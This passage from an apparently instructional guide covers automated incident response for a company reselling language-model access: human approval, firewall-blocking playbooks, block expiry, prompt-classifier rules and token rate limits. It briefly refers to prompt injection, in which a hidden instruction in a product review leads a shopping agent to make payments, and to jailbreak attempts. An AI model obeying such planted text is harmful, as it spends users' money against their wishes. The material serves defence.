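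Another ten-minute window costs the invented company $120 if the thief can use the key without restriction, and $4 if the limit is already in place. Lowering the limit therefore gives the company time to collect more evidence or ask a person, at little cost.

### Approval by a person

Commercial products differ on whether a person must approve a block. Check Point's *Block attacking IP with malicious reputation identified by WAF Application Security* describes approval as a checkbox that the company recommends leaving off. Automatic blocks then last a day by default. Huawei Cloud's *Auto Blocking for High-risk Alerts* describes a playbook that blocks the source addresses in high-risk alerts without an approval step. Check Point's product blocks only addresses with a bad reputation, which is some evidence of an attack. A high-risk label may show only how serious an attack would be, so it is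 a poor substitute for the probability in the cost rule.

Security staff should involve other teams in this decision. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that security staff identify which parts of a response to automate, while developers work out how the response would affect the organisation's own services and legal or risk specialists check the regulatory consequences.

An approval request has to give the reviewer enough information to disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a request for actions by AI agents, and most of it applies here. The request has a plain summary, the reasons for the action, a colour that shows how easily someone can reverse it, and buttons to approve, reject or modify it. For the stolen key, the summary might read: "Suspend key-3112-a, which sent 3,000 requests in ten minutes from a new address. Customer 3,112 will lose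 service." The modify button would let the analyst choose a lower limit instead.

The request should also make clear what happens if nobody answers. The guide recommends that the agent wait, which is sensible for sending an email, but here it lets the thief keep spending. The company can avoid most of this loss by lowering the limit automatically and asking for approval only to suspend the key. A 30-minute wait then costs $12 instead of $360.

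People also approve requests without reading them. In a study of 16 users of AI agents, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

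These people were using agents for their own work, and trained security analysts may be more careful. But analysts would face similar pressure, since approving a response to each of 731 alerts a day would mean a request about every two minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a high approval rate does not prove that reviewers trust the system. It suggests asking for extra confirmation only when an action is hard to reverse, which would include deleting a key but not deactivating one, since that can be undone.

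*Options, Not Clicks* tested another remedy, limiting what a careless click can do. In its system, "Always Allow" applied only within a set boundary, such as one folder, whereas the ordinary version allowed any use of the tool. An analyst's approval could likewise apply to only one key for one hour.

Careless reviewing is hard to notice when most proposals are correct. If 90% of the proposed suspensions are correct, an analyst who approves all of them without reading will be right 90% of the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also describes testing whether reviewers notice planted proposals that are harmless but clearly wrong, which the system intercepts before they take effect.

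The company can use the results to judge whether approval is worth the delay. Suppose it has already lowered the limit and is 90% sure of an attack. An analyst who catches every wrong suspension prevents an average of $195 in harm per proposal, while the wait adds about $11 of theft. If the analyst catches only a quarter of the planted errors, the benefit falls to about $49, and the analyst's time may cost much of that.

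## Writing the playbook that changes the firewall

The gateway can suspend a stolen key, but that doesn't stop an attacker who is still looking for a valid one. Suppose the invented company's gateway refuses 400 requests in ten minutes, all from one address and each with a different invalid key. Someone is probably testing a list of leaked keys. The requests have only the address in common, and a firewall rule can block it.

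A playbook that changes the firewall has nine steps. An alert triggers it. It then gathers more facts about the address in the alert, which security teams call enrichment, checks an allow list of addresses it must not block, and decides whether to act. If it acts, it changes the firewall, confirms that the block works, notifies affected users, lifts the block after a set time and records what it did.

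### Microsoft's template

The Sentinel loop that adds an attacker's address to a blocking rule uses a playbook template called Block-IPAzureWAF. *Automated Detection and Response for Azure WAF with Sentinel* (ShabazShaik, 2022), a post on Microsoft's network security blog, explains its logic. During set-up, an administrator specifies whether the firewall protects Front Door, Microsoft's global network, or Application Gateway, which works in one region. If the administrator enters both, the playbook changes only the Front Door firewall, because a block there applies worldwide. Traffic that reaches the Application Gateway by another route would still get through.

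Microsoft says this kind of playbook is built to run on incidents that contain an IP address. The ready-made detection rules look for database commands and malicious scripts in web requests, so to catch someone testing keys, the company would have to write its own rule for the gateway's log and mark which field contains the sender's address. The gateway sits behind other servers, so it may log a proxy's address instead of the original sender's. Blocking that address may do nothing, or it may cut off every customer who comes through the proxy.

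The playbook keeps all the addresses in one custom rule, called SentinelBlockIP. According to Microsoft, the firewall applies this rule before its standard attack patterns, so it rejects any request from a listed address, regardless of content.

Users' comments under the blog post describe two ways the change can fail. In one case, an alert contained two addresses, and the playbook joined them into a single string of digits that Azure rejected as invalid. Another user found that the playbook failed when the firewall also had rate-limit rules, because it copied the existing rules back without a setting that rate-limit rules need. Her team fixed this by handling those rules separately and removing two loops. These are only a few reports, and Microsoft may have corrected the template since. Still, both failures would have left the attacker unblocked, so a playbook should alert someone when its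 change fails.

Neither ShabazShaik nor Microsoft describes a step that removes an address, so the invented company should assume that each block lasts until someone deletes it. At ten new addresses a day, the rule would contain 3,650 after a year. If cloud providers later assigned one in 100 of those addresses to the company's customers, about 36 customers would lose access because of what a previous user of their address did.

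The published sequence also goes straight from the alert to the change, with no enrichment and no allow list. That may be acceptable for an obvious database attack from a single machine, but it is risky for an address that many people share.

### Checks before the block

The most useful fact about an address is who else uses it. The playbook can use the gateway's log to count the accounts that sent valid requests from there in the past day. It should include only accounts that used the address before the tests began, because a valid key that first appears during the tests may be one the attacker has just found.

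Suppose the company estimates that leaving the tester alone for an hour would cost $200 on average, mostly because of the chance that one key works. Blocking the address for an hour costs each legitimate account behind it $50. Those accounts lose service even if the attack is real, so the block is worthwhile only if:

*p × $200 > n × $50*

Here *p* is the probability that the alert is a real attack and *n* is the number of legitimate accounts using the address. If there are none, blocking the address disrupts no legitimate account. With one account, blocking is justified only if *p* exceeds 25%, and with three, only if it exceeds 75%. With four or more, blocking is never justified, and the gateway should keep refusing the invalid keys.

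The allow list covers addresses where this calculation would be pointless, such as the company's own offices, its monitoring service and the fixed addresses of large customers. When an alert involves one of these addresses, the playbook should pass the alert to an analyst, since a computer in a trusted office may be infected.

An allow list can also be a rule in the firewall. Security Automations for AWS WAF, a ready-made set of firewall rules and functions from AWS, has one list of allowed addresses and one of denied addresses. Staff add trusted sources to the first list by hand, as AWS's *Modify the allowed and denied IP sets (optional)* explains. In a firewall that stops at the first match, an allow rule at the top exempts its addresses from every later check, including checks for attack patterns. If the deny rule comes first, a customer whom the playbook has blocked by mistake stays blocked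 even if their address is on the allow list. A list that only the playbook reads avoids both problems, because the playbook won't block the listed addresses and the firewall still inspects their traffic.

### Two playbooks and one list

Microsoft's template keeps addresses inside a firewall rule, whereas AWS keeps them in a separate list, called an IP set, that a rule refers to. According to AWS's *UpdateIPSet*, each update replaces the whole list. Suppose the list contains address A, and two playbooks read it at the same time. The first adds B and saves A and B, then the second adds C and saves A and C. Without a safeguard, both playbooks would report success, but B would no longer be blocked.

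AWS prevents this with a lock token, which marks the state of the list when a playbook read it. When the first playbook saves its change, the second playbook's token becomes out of date and its update fails. The second playbook then has to read the list again and repeat its change.

Sumo Logic's *AWS WAF*, the manual for a connector between the firewall and a SOAR product, recommends fetching the latest token before every update. That works only if the playbook also bases its update on the latest list. If it sent a new token with its old list, the firewall would accept the update and B would still be erased.

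The pseudocode below avoids this by keeping a separate table of blocks and making the firewall's list match it.

```
when an alert arrives, for each address in it:
    if it is not one valid address, or is on the allow list:
        tell an analyst and skip it
    if the decision rule does not support a block:
        skip it
    if 50 blocks are already active:
        ask an analyst and skip it
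    unless the table has a row for this alert and address:
        add one, with end time = alert time + 1 hour
    run update_firewall

update_firewall (also runs every minute):
    repeat up to 5 times:
        read the firewall's list and its lock token
        then read the table
        wanted = addresses whose end time has not passed,
                 except those on the allow list
        if the list already matches wanted: stop
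        save wanted, using the lock token
        if the save succeeds: stop
        wait a short random time
    tell an analyst
```

Alert systems sometimes deliver the same alert twice, so the playbook has to be safe to run again. A second run finds the existing row and adds nothing. The block's end time depends on when the alert happened, so a duplicate doesn't extend the block, and one that arrives two hours late has no effect. If the playbook crashes after adding the row, the next run of *update_firewall* applies the block within about a minute.

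The playbook has to fetch the token before it reads the table. If it read the table first, another playbook could add an address and update the firewall before the first one fetched its token. The first would then have a valid token but an old copy of the table, and its update would remove the new address. Some databases can briefly return old data, so the table read also has to return the latest rows.

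Under this design, any address an analyst adds directly to the firewall's list disappears within a minute, so analysts should add manual blocks to the table or keep them in a separate list.

Sumo Logic lists a default quota of 100 AWS IP sets per region, which customers can ask AWS to raise, so a playbook should reuse existing sets rather than create one for each incident. Each set contains either IPv4 or IPv6 addresses, so the company needs two. Blocking a single IPv6 address achieves little because one connection can often use any address in a very large range. The playbook would have to block the whole range, written as /64.

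### Confirming the block

AWS can accept an update before the firewall enforces it everywhere, which usually takes one to two minutes according to Sumo Logic. A block can also fail permanently. If addresses on the block list still get through, Sumo Logic advises checking that a rule uses the list and that the firewall containing that rule is attached to the right service.

Three minutes after the change, the playbook can test for this by searching the firewall's log for requests from the address. If it finds blocked requests and no recent allowed ones, the change is confirmed. It should send any allowed request to an analyst. If the address has sent nothing, the playbook should record the block as unconfirmed.

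On Front Door, this check has to wait about 20 minutes. Changes queue there, so it also makes sense to collect addresses for a few minutes and submit them together.

### Permissions

Block-IPAzureWAF needs the Contributor role on both the Front Door service and its firewall policy. Microsoft lists Contributor among its "privileged administrator roles". The playbook receives the role through an identity that Azure manages, so nobody has to store a password for it. But the role allows far more than blocking an address. An attacker who gained control of the playbook could switch the firewall to logging only, or change where Front Door sends customers' traffic.

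The company could give the playbook access only to the firewall policy. That would protect the traffic settings, but the playbook adds an address by rewriting the policy's custom rules, so it could still delete or weaken any of them.

AWS's separate list allows narrower permissions. The pseudocode needs only two firewall operations, reading and updating an IP set, and AWS can limit both to the playbook's own lists. According to AWS's *Security*, a page in the manual for its ready-made solution, that solution also gives its functions only the least privileges. Sumo Logic's connector requests broader permissions, including permission to create and delete lists and rule groups. For an "access denied" error, Sumo Logic advises making sure the account has permission for every firewall operation, which would fix the error but remove the protection that narrow permissions provide.

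Even a playbook with only the narrow permission can cause a complete outage. AWS accepts any address range except the one that covers the whole internet, so a playbook could add two ranges that each cover half and block every IPv4 customer. The permission system can't prevent this, so the playbook's code has to reject anything larger than a single IPv4 address or one IPv6 /64 range. The same check should apply if a language model writes the rule.

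The playbook should be able to read the allow list but not change it. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the playbook could protect their own address from being blocked.

### How long a block should last

Check Point's one-day default applies only to automatic blocks. If the company requires an administrator's approval, a separate setting controls the duration, and the product sends the administrator a notification for approval when that time runs out. AWS's solution has no expiry unless the customer sets one, and the minimum is 15 minutes.

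A longer block gives less protection than it might seem to. Suppose the tester keeps the same address and returns as soon as each block ends, and the fastest loop takes six minutes to block that address again. The table shows the share of time the tester would be active.

| Length of each block | Time the tester is active | Time lost by a customer blocked in error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 29% | 15 minutes |
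| 1 hour | 9% | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 1 day |

Lengthening a block from an hour to a day stops most of the remaining tests, but every mistaken block also lasts 24 times as long. Block length makes no difference to a tester who rents a new address after each block. The invented company therefore does better to block an address for an hour the first time, and for longer only if the same address returns.

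The time a change takes to spread also affects how long a block lasts. On Front Door, a 15-minute block might expire before it reaches every server. Removing a block is another change, which can also take 20 minutes, so a one-hour block could last up to 80 minutes on some servers.

AWS has published two ways to remove old blocks. In one, an example on its security blog, a detection from GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, starts a function that checks a table for an existing block before adding the address. AWS says a second function runs every five minutes and removes expired entries. The example blocks the address in both the web firewall and a lower-level network filter, so the second function has to clear both. If it cleared only the firewall, the network filter would still block the customer, and the firewall's log would not show why.

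The newer solution writes the addresses and an end time to a database. The database deletes the entry after that time, which triggers a function that updates the firewall. AWS warns that the database may delete entries late, depending on its size and activity, and gives no maximum delay. Each update to the list also records every address then on it, with a new end time. As AWS describes it, the function removes an address when the first of these records expires, so blocking the address again shortly before then would apparently not extend the block.

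The same solution can remove entries from the allow list. That guards against old entries for addresses that have since changed hands, but it could also remove a large customer's protection without anyone deciding to. AWS can send an email when it removes expired addresses, and the company should turn that on for at least the allow list.

### Telling the user and keeping a record

The tester has no account, so there is nobody to notify. But if the playbook blocks an IP address that customers have used, their software will stop working, and they may spend hours looking for the fault in their own systems. The company should email the contact it had on file before the incident, because a thief with access to the account might have changed the contact details since. The email can give the reason for the block, a reference number and the time the block ends.

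The firewall's response to a blocked address should include the reference number but not when the block ends. A legitimate customer can then quote the number to the support team, and an attacker won't learn exactly when to return.

For each block, the record should contain the alert, the evidence from enrichment, the version of the playbook and the name of anyone who approved the change. It should also contain the firewall's list before and after the change, and the times when the playbook requested, confirmed and removed the block. The team will need this record if a customer asks a week later why requests failed on Tuesday, because the firewall's current list shows only what is blocked now.

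The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends copying the evidence before containing an attack. Blocking an address doesn't destroy evidence, although it can stop more from arriving. Other responses do destroy evidence. Resetting an agent's memory, for example, may erase the only copy of the hostile instruction, so the playbook has to save the memory first.

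### Firewall rules that read the prompt

Some firewalls can now examine the meaning of a prompt before the model receives it. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that filters and delivers web traffic, sells this as AI Security for Apps. Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* shows three uses.

The first rule, intended for a customer support chatbot, blocks prompts that Cloudflare's classifier labels as violent crime or hate. It would be a bad rule for the invented company, whose customers might include a criminal defence firm that needs to summarise a murder case.

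The second rule applies to requests from outside the United States when the prompt has an injection score below 25 and the sender has a bot score below 10. A low injection score means a likely injection, and a bot score below 10 indicates a program rather than a browser. Cloudflare says that combining the signals greatly reduces false positives but gives no figures.

Two of these signals are nearly useless for an API. Almost every legitimate request comes from a program, so nearly all the company's traffic could meet the second condition, and every foreign customer meets the third. A law firm in Berlin that uploads a case file quoting a jailbreak might meet all three. The company would do better to combine the injection score with a signal specific to the account, such as a first request from a new address.

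The third rule blocks card and bank account numbers unless they come from the company's own network. This suits a bank whose staff use an assistant to handle payments, but the invented company's customers upload contracts that often contain bank details, so the rule would stop ordinary work.

None of these rules would catch the hidden instruction in the product review, because that text never passes through the firewall.

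When one of these rules blocks a prompt, Cloudflare sends its response to the application, not directly to the user. A chat page normally expects JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, but Cloudflare's default block page is HTML, the format of web pages. If the chat page tries to read the HTML as JSON, the user may see an error, a broken page or nothing, and will probably send the same question again.

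Cloudflare therefore recommends writing a custom JSON response for each rule, with a short message such as a request to rephrase the question. The application first checks whether the request succeeded. If it failed, the application shows the message from the JSON response, or a default message if the response isn't JSON. The application needs the default message even when every prompt rule has a custom response, because a different part of the firewall may have blocked the request.

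With an API, the customer's software receives the block, and the invented company can't change that software. The response should therefore have the same format as the API's other errors and contain a fixed code for a content block. Software that can't tell a content block from a temporary fault may keep sending the same prompt. An agent that retried ten times a minute would produce 300 refusals in half an hour, which looks like a persistent jailbreak attempt. A second playbook might then block the customer's address.

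### Standards for playbooks

Block-IPAzureWAF runs only in Microsoft's system. CACAO, short for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations, is a format for writing playbooks that different products can read. The standards organisation OASIS publishes it, and the specification, *CACAO Security Playbooks v2.0*, is dated 27 November 2023.

A CACAO playbook is a set of linked steps. An *action* step runs a command or gives a person an instruction, an *if* step chooses between two paths, and a *while* step repeats other steps. The invented company's playbook would be a "mitigation" playbook, which reduces an attack's effects without removing the cause. It would check the allow-list with an *if* step, retry saving the list with a *while* step, and get an analyst's approval through an *action* step with a manual command.

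The format makes the order of the steps portable, but the commands inside them still depend on the product, so a call that updates an AWS list does nothing in Azure. CACAO also supports digital signatures, which can show who issued a playbook and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether its rules are good.

The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an OASIS project, includes six sample playbooks for attacks on AI systems. The most relevant one handles prompt injection, and its response depends on the source of the hostile text. If the text came from the user, the playbook suspends the session and alerts a person. If it came from a retrieved document, the playbook filters or removes the document. If it came from the agent's configuration, the playbook takes the agent offline. In the product-review example, the playbook would remove the review and leave the user's account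 alone.

That sample needs changes before a CACAO product could be expected to run it, because its "decision" step and "incident-response" playbook type aren't in the framework's own list of CACAO terms. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends six parts for any playbook: the incident type, detection, severity, containment, recovery and communication. The list omits expiry, so a team that followed it exactly could produce another playbook whose blocks never end. The coalition's table of responsibilities is more helpful because it gives product managers the final say on a playbook's severity and priority. They are likely to know better than security analysts how cutting off a customer would affect the business.

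The incident response guide from NIST, the US standards institute, is more general. SP 800-61 revision 3 (2025) groups the work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It describes the results to achieve and leaves the procedure to each organisation. A company can use it to check that somebody is responsible for each part of a response, but it doesn't specify how long to block an address. Revision 3 is still the current version, and NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update as future work. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI.

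NIST's guidance on AI and cybersecurity is less settled. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is an initial preliminary draft, released for comment in December 2025. NIST held a workshop the next month to help prepare the next draft. The profile covers both protecting AI systems and using AI in defence, but a company should not yet build its procedures around its wording.

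NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, which excludes stolen keys and agents that follow hidden instructions.

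Its practice of verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes activity is still useful in those cases. The playbook can safely unblock an address after an hour, because it can block the address again if the tests restart. But it should not restore a shopping agent's payment tool on a timer, because the hostile review may still be on the page and one more payment is enough to do the damage.

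## Changing rate limits at the API gateway

A playbook can also leave a key working but reduce the spending allowed on it. This requires less certainty than blocking the key, because a customer restricted by mistake still gets some service. How much a limit saves depends on what the gateway counts and over what period.

### Fixed windows, sliding windows and buckets

A fixed window counts use within each minute, hour or month, and the count resets to zero when the next one starts. It is simple and can match billing periods, but it allows bursts where two windows meet. Under a limit of 10 requests a minute, an attacker could send 10 requests at 12:00:59 and 10 more at 12:01:00.

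A sliding window always covers the most recent minute. Storing the time of every request takes memory, so many gateways estimate the total from two counts:

*estimated use = this minute's count + last minute's count × share of last minute still in the window*

Suppose an account sent 10 requests in the previous minute and 2 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The estimate is 2 + 10 × 0.75 = 9.5, so one more request would exceed a limit of 10. The formula assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spaced.

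A token bucket is a store of permits that refills at a constant rate up to a maximum. Each request uses up permits, and the gateway refuses a request if too few are left. The "tokens" in the name are the permits, and one permit can stand for a request or for one text token. If the bucket has size *B* and refills at rate *r*, the most anyone can use in time *t* is:

*B + rt*

This is because the bucket contains at most *B* at the start and gains at most *rt* afterwards.

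Traefik's *Token Rate Limit & Quota*, the manual for another gateway, recommends the bucket for bursty traffic and the sliding window for strict budgets. A small bucket can refuse requests from customers who are well under their limit. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a limit of 60 requests a minute might be enforced as one request a second, so a customer who sends five at once could have some refused.

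The table shows three settings applied to the stolen key, which sends 300 requests a minute, each of 8,000 tokens. The last setting is a bucket that holds 60,000 text tokens and refills at 15,000 a minute, the rate at which the busiest legitimate account normally uses them.

| Limit on the stolen key | Tokens in the first hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144 million | $720 |
| 10 requests a minute | 4.8 million | $24 |
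| 15,000 text tokens a minute, 60,000 in reserve | 960,000 | $4.80 |

The request limit also fails if the thief sends longer requests. Ten requests a minute of 100,000 tokens each would cost $300 an hour, whereas the token limit would still hold the cost to $4.80. But a token limit alone does little against short prompts. The 300 jailbreak attempts of 200 tokens each total exactly 60,000 tokens, so the reserve would let them all through at once. The company should require each request to pass both limits.

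The bucket's reserve lets an ordinary customer send one long contract without waiting. It doesn't help a customer whose coding agent makes 10 calls a minute, each using 50,000 tokens, because the bucket takes more than three minutes to refill by that amount. That customer needs a separate, higher limit.

### Counting tokens before the answer exists

A model generates its answer one token at a time and stops when it produces an end marker, so nobody knows the length of the answer when the request arrives. The gateway can count the input tokens, and the request may set a maximum output length, often called *max_tokens*.

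The simplest method is to count a request's tokens against the limit after the response arrives. agentgateway's *Rate limiting for LLMs* describes a request that uses 1,200 tokens under a limit of 1,000 a minute. That request succeeds, and the gateway refuses later ones until the window resets.

Going over the limit by one request does little harm, but a thief sends many at once. Suppose each answer takes ten seconds and the thief sends five requests a second. About 50 requests get through before the gateway counts the first answer. If the count resets every minute, this happens every minute, and a limit of 15,000 tokens a minute lets the thief spend about $120 an hour. A bucket that can go below zero works much better because it blocks requests until the refill has made up for the excess. The thief would then get three bursts in the hour, costing about $6.40 in total.

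The safer method is to reserve tokens in advance. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes how Bedrock deducts the input tokens plus *max_tokens* from the customer's quota at the start of a request, adjusts the deduction while the model generates output, and returns the unused tokens at the end. In its example, a request with 4,000 countable input tokens and a maximum of 32,000 output tokens reserves 36,000. The model generates only 1,000 output tokens, each of which counts as five for that model, so the final deduction is 9,000.

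If the invented company's gateway reserved tokens in this way, a request made with a stolen key, with 7,600 input tokens and a maximum of 2,000 output tokens, would reserve 9,600. Six such requests would nearly empty the bucket, and the gateway would refuse the seventh immediately. But a legitimate customer who sets *max_tokens* to 32,000 could run only one request at a time. The gateway can avoid this by capping *max_tokens* at the length its customers need.

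Model providers count output tokens toward rate limits differently. Anthropic estimates the input at the start and counts output as the model produces it, so a high *max_tokens* doesn't use up the limit. OpenAI counts the larger of *max_tokens* and an estimate based on the length of the request, according to its *Rate limits*. On Bedrock's other endpoint, generation stops if the output quota runs out, and the response includes the reason for the cutoff, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. An application that ignores that reason could present a truncated contract summary as complete.

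Microsoft's Azure API Management can estimate a prompt's token count before sending it to the model and refuse the prompt if the limit is already exceeded. With estimation off, it detects the excess from the model's response and blocks later requests. Microsoft warns that simultaneous requests can exceed the limit because the length of the answers is still unknown. When estimating, the gateway counts every image as 1,200 tokens, so a contract scanned as 50 images would use up a 60,000-token reserve.

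Kong's *AI Rate Limiting Advanced Policy* lists the delay as a known limitation, since the cost of a request affects only the next one. Its gateway can limit money instead of tokens, which is useful when models have different prices. Kong's *AI Rate Limiting Advanced*, the manual for the plugin version, gives the formula, with prices per million tokens:

*cost = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000*

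Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based Rate Limiting* recommends counting nothing against the limit when a request arrives, then counting the tokens reported in the response. The company can weight each kind of token. In an example from Envoy AI Gateway's *Quota Policy*, output tokens count six times as much as ordinary input tokens, and input tokens that the provider has stored from an earlier request count a tenth as much as ordinary ones.

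| | Microsoft's Azure API Management | Kong | Envoy AI Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge before the answer | Optional estimate of the prompt | None for standard token counts | None in the recommended set-up |
| Unit | Tokens | Tokens or money | Tokens, with optional weights |
| Counters | Separate for each gateway | On each machine or shared | Shared through a database |
| Response over the limit | 429 for a rate, 403 for a quota | 429 | 429 |

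None of these settings sets aside tokens for the answer, so the company should also limit how many requests one key can have in progress. With a maximum of five, a burst from the stolen key could exceed the token limit by about 40,000 tokens, which would cost about 20 cents.

### Limits by key, user and model

A gateway keeps a separate counter for each value the company chooses, such as each user or team. An agentgateway example combines three limits: 60 requests a minute for each user, 100,000 tokens an hour for each team, and 20,000 tokens an hour for each user on each model. With per-model limits, a company can allow more use of cheap models than expensive ones. A limit per network address affects everyone who shares that address.

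A thief with a stolen API key can make up user IDs and get a full allowance for each one, so the hypothetical company should limit each key as well as each user. In Envoy AI Gateway's example request, the sender supplies the user ID in a header, so the company should overwrite that header with its own value.

Some settings look stricter than they are. Under Envoy AI Gateway's quota rules, the gateway accepts a request if any matching quota has room. If the company set a quota of 5,000 tokens an hour per customer alongside a general quota of 10,000, a thief who had used up the customer's 5,000 could continue on the general quota. The gateway also ignores a quota, without an error, if the model's name doesn't match the name in the routing settings. Kong applies the limit for the model the customer requested, so if that model fails and the gateway switches to another, the request may succeed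 even though the second model has reached its limit.

### Limits spread over several machines or accounts

Microsoft's gateway counts tokens separately in each region, so a thief who sends requests to three regions could get three times the limit. The same problem arises within one region if each machine keeps its own count. With ten machines, the thief could spend up to $48 on the stolen key in the first hour under the token limit, instead of $4.80. That $48 is twice what the thief could spend under the simple request limit.

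Shared counters mostly solve this, but the machines may update them only at intervals. In Kong's example, ten machines enforce a limit of 1,000 requests per five seconds and share their counts every half second. Each machine receives 20 requests a second, so up to 10 of its requests may be missing from the shared count. Across all ten machines, up to 100 requests may be missing, which would allow traffic to exceed the limit by 10%. This assumes that traffic arrives at the permitted rate, and a thief who sends requests faster could exceed the limit by more.

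If the machines running Kong's gateway lose contact with the shared database, each one counts requests separately. This keeps customers online but weakens the limit, so the company should raise an alert when it happens. Alternatively, the company can route each customer to the same machine every time, which makes that machine's local count nearly accurate.

Attackers can also split their use among accounts. The 100 accounts in the cost attack would spend $30,000 an hour without a token limit, and could still spend about $450 an hour with a limit of 15,000 tokens a minute each. Anthropic may start new customers below its standard limits and raise their limits automatically as they build up a history, partly to prevent fraud. If the invented company started new accounts at 1,500 tokens a minute, the 100 accounts could spend only about $45 an hour. Once analysts had linked the accounts by payment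 method, they could put them all under one shared limit, which would reduce the total to $4.50 an hour.

Rate limits are much less effective against an attacker who copies a model slowly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists query throttling among the defences against an attacker who sends many queries to extract a model. But an account that sends five requests an hour would stay below any limit that ordinary customers could accept.

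### Lowering and restoring a limit

A permanent limit reduces losses even before an alert. Suppose every ordinary account is limited to 120,000 tokens a minute, eight times what the busiest one uses. The thief can then spend only 60 cents a minute instead of $12, apart from the initial reserve. Lowering the limit to 15,000 during a half-hour wait for an analyst saves about $16. If lowering it wrongly still costs $50, the company should be about 76% sure of a theft before doing so, compared with 13% when the key had no limit.

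Lowering limits automatically is more useful for accounts with high limits, such as the customer with the coding agent. The playbook needs a way to change one customer's limit quickly. Envoy AI Gateway can read the limit from data that another component attaches to each request. For example, the service that checks the key can also return that customer's limit. The playbook then changes only one number in that service's records, and if the service rereads them for every request, the new limit applies to the next one.

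A limit of zero suspends the customer, although one more request gets through if the gateway counts tokens only after responding. A failed lookup must not return zero, because a database error would then suspend legitimate customers. If the lookup returns no limit, the gateway uses a general default, which the Envoy AI Gateway project recommends keeping low. Older versions of the gateway ignore the individual limit without warning and always use the default.

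The playbook could work like this:

```
when the evidence justifies a lower limit for a key:
    unless a normal limit is already saved for it:
        save the current limit as the normal limit
    set the limit to one eighth of the normal limit
    review in 30 minutes

at each review:
    if an analyst has confirmed an attack:
        suspend the key and stop
    if there is new evidence of an attack:
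        keep the limit, tell an analyst, review in 30 minutes
    otherwise:
        double the limit, up to the normal limit
        if it is back to normal: delete the saved value
        else: review in 30 minutes
```

Without the check for a saved value, a second alert would record the lowered limit as normal, and the customer would never get the original limit back. Refusals alone shouldn't count as new evidence, because a legitimate agent that needs more than the lowered limit will also have requests refused.

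If the agent customer's normal limit is 600,000 tokens a minute, the limit changes as follows:

| Time since the alert | Tokens a minute | Most a thief could spend per half hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 600,000 | $90 |
| First 30 minutes | 75,000 | $11.25 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 150,000 | $22.50 |
| 60 to 90 minutes | 300,000 | $45 |
| After 90 minutes | 600,000 | $90 |

A thief who stops for half an hour and returns gets only a quarter of the original limit, and the company has another chance to detect the theft. A legitimate customer waits up to 90 minutes for full service unless an analyst restores it sooner.

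When an agent has stopped making progress, its session should be ended rather than slowed down. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes an agent that retries a failing tool through the night, using up its token budget on legitimate requests. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends throttling sustained heavy use but stopping runaway sessions, with separate budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day. The invented customer's faulty agent cost $187 in half an hour. A budget of $20 per task would have stopped it after about 61 calls, or six minutes.

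### What clients do when the gateway refuses

A gateway that refuses a request for exceeding a rate limit normally returns status 429, "Too Many Requests". The response can include a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait. With a token bucket, the gateway can calculate it:

*wait = (tokens needed − tokens left) ÷ refill rate*

If the bucket is empty and refills at 15,000 tokens a minute, an 8,000-token request has to wait 32 seconds.

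OpenAI advises clients to treat the header's value as a minimum wait and add a small random delay, so that they don't all return at once. If the header is missing, they should use exponential backoff, increasing the wait after each failure. Waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds add up to 31 seconds. Without the random delay, a client that gave up after five retries would therefore stop one second too early, which is a reason to send the header.

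A retry storm starts when many clients, or several layers of one program, resend refused requests. An agent may have three layers that retry: the provider's software library, the agent framework and a job scheduler. If each makes one attempt and three retries, a single model call can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. After a limit is lowered, twenty parallel tasks making one call each could then send 1,280 requests. OpenAI recommends turning off the library's retries or including them in the application's own limit.

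OpenAI counts failed requests towards its per-minute limit, so a client that keeps retrying can prolong its own lockout. At the invented company, the 1,280 requests could trigger the alert for more than 100 requests a minute, and the playbook would treat the effect of its own restriction as new evidence of an attack. The detection rule should count refused requests separately.

Some 429 errors can't be resolved by waiting. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists 429 as the status for a temporary rate limit, an empty prepaid balance and a spending limit, with different error codes. Anthropic also returns 429 when a customer reaches its monthly spending cap, but without a Retry-After header, and retries fail until access resumes. An agent that checks only the status could keep retrying for weeks. The invented company should use 429 only for temporary limits and return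 a different status for a suspended key.

Many gateways also send the customer's limit and remaining allowance with each response. These figures help legitimate software slow down in time, but a thief can also use them to send requests as fast as the limit allows. Kong lets the company hide them.

### Provider quotas and spending caps

The model provider applies its own limits to the company's total use, and it may count tokens differently. For several recent models, AWS counts each output token as ten. A normal request with 1,100 input and 400 output tokens would therefore use 5,100 tokens of quota. At that rate, the invented company's customers would need a quota of about 3.5 million tokens a minute to process about 1.04 million.

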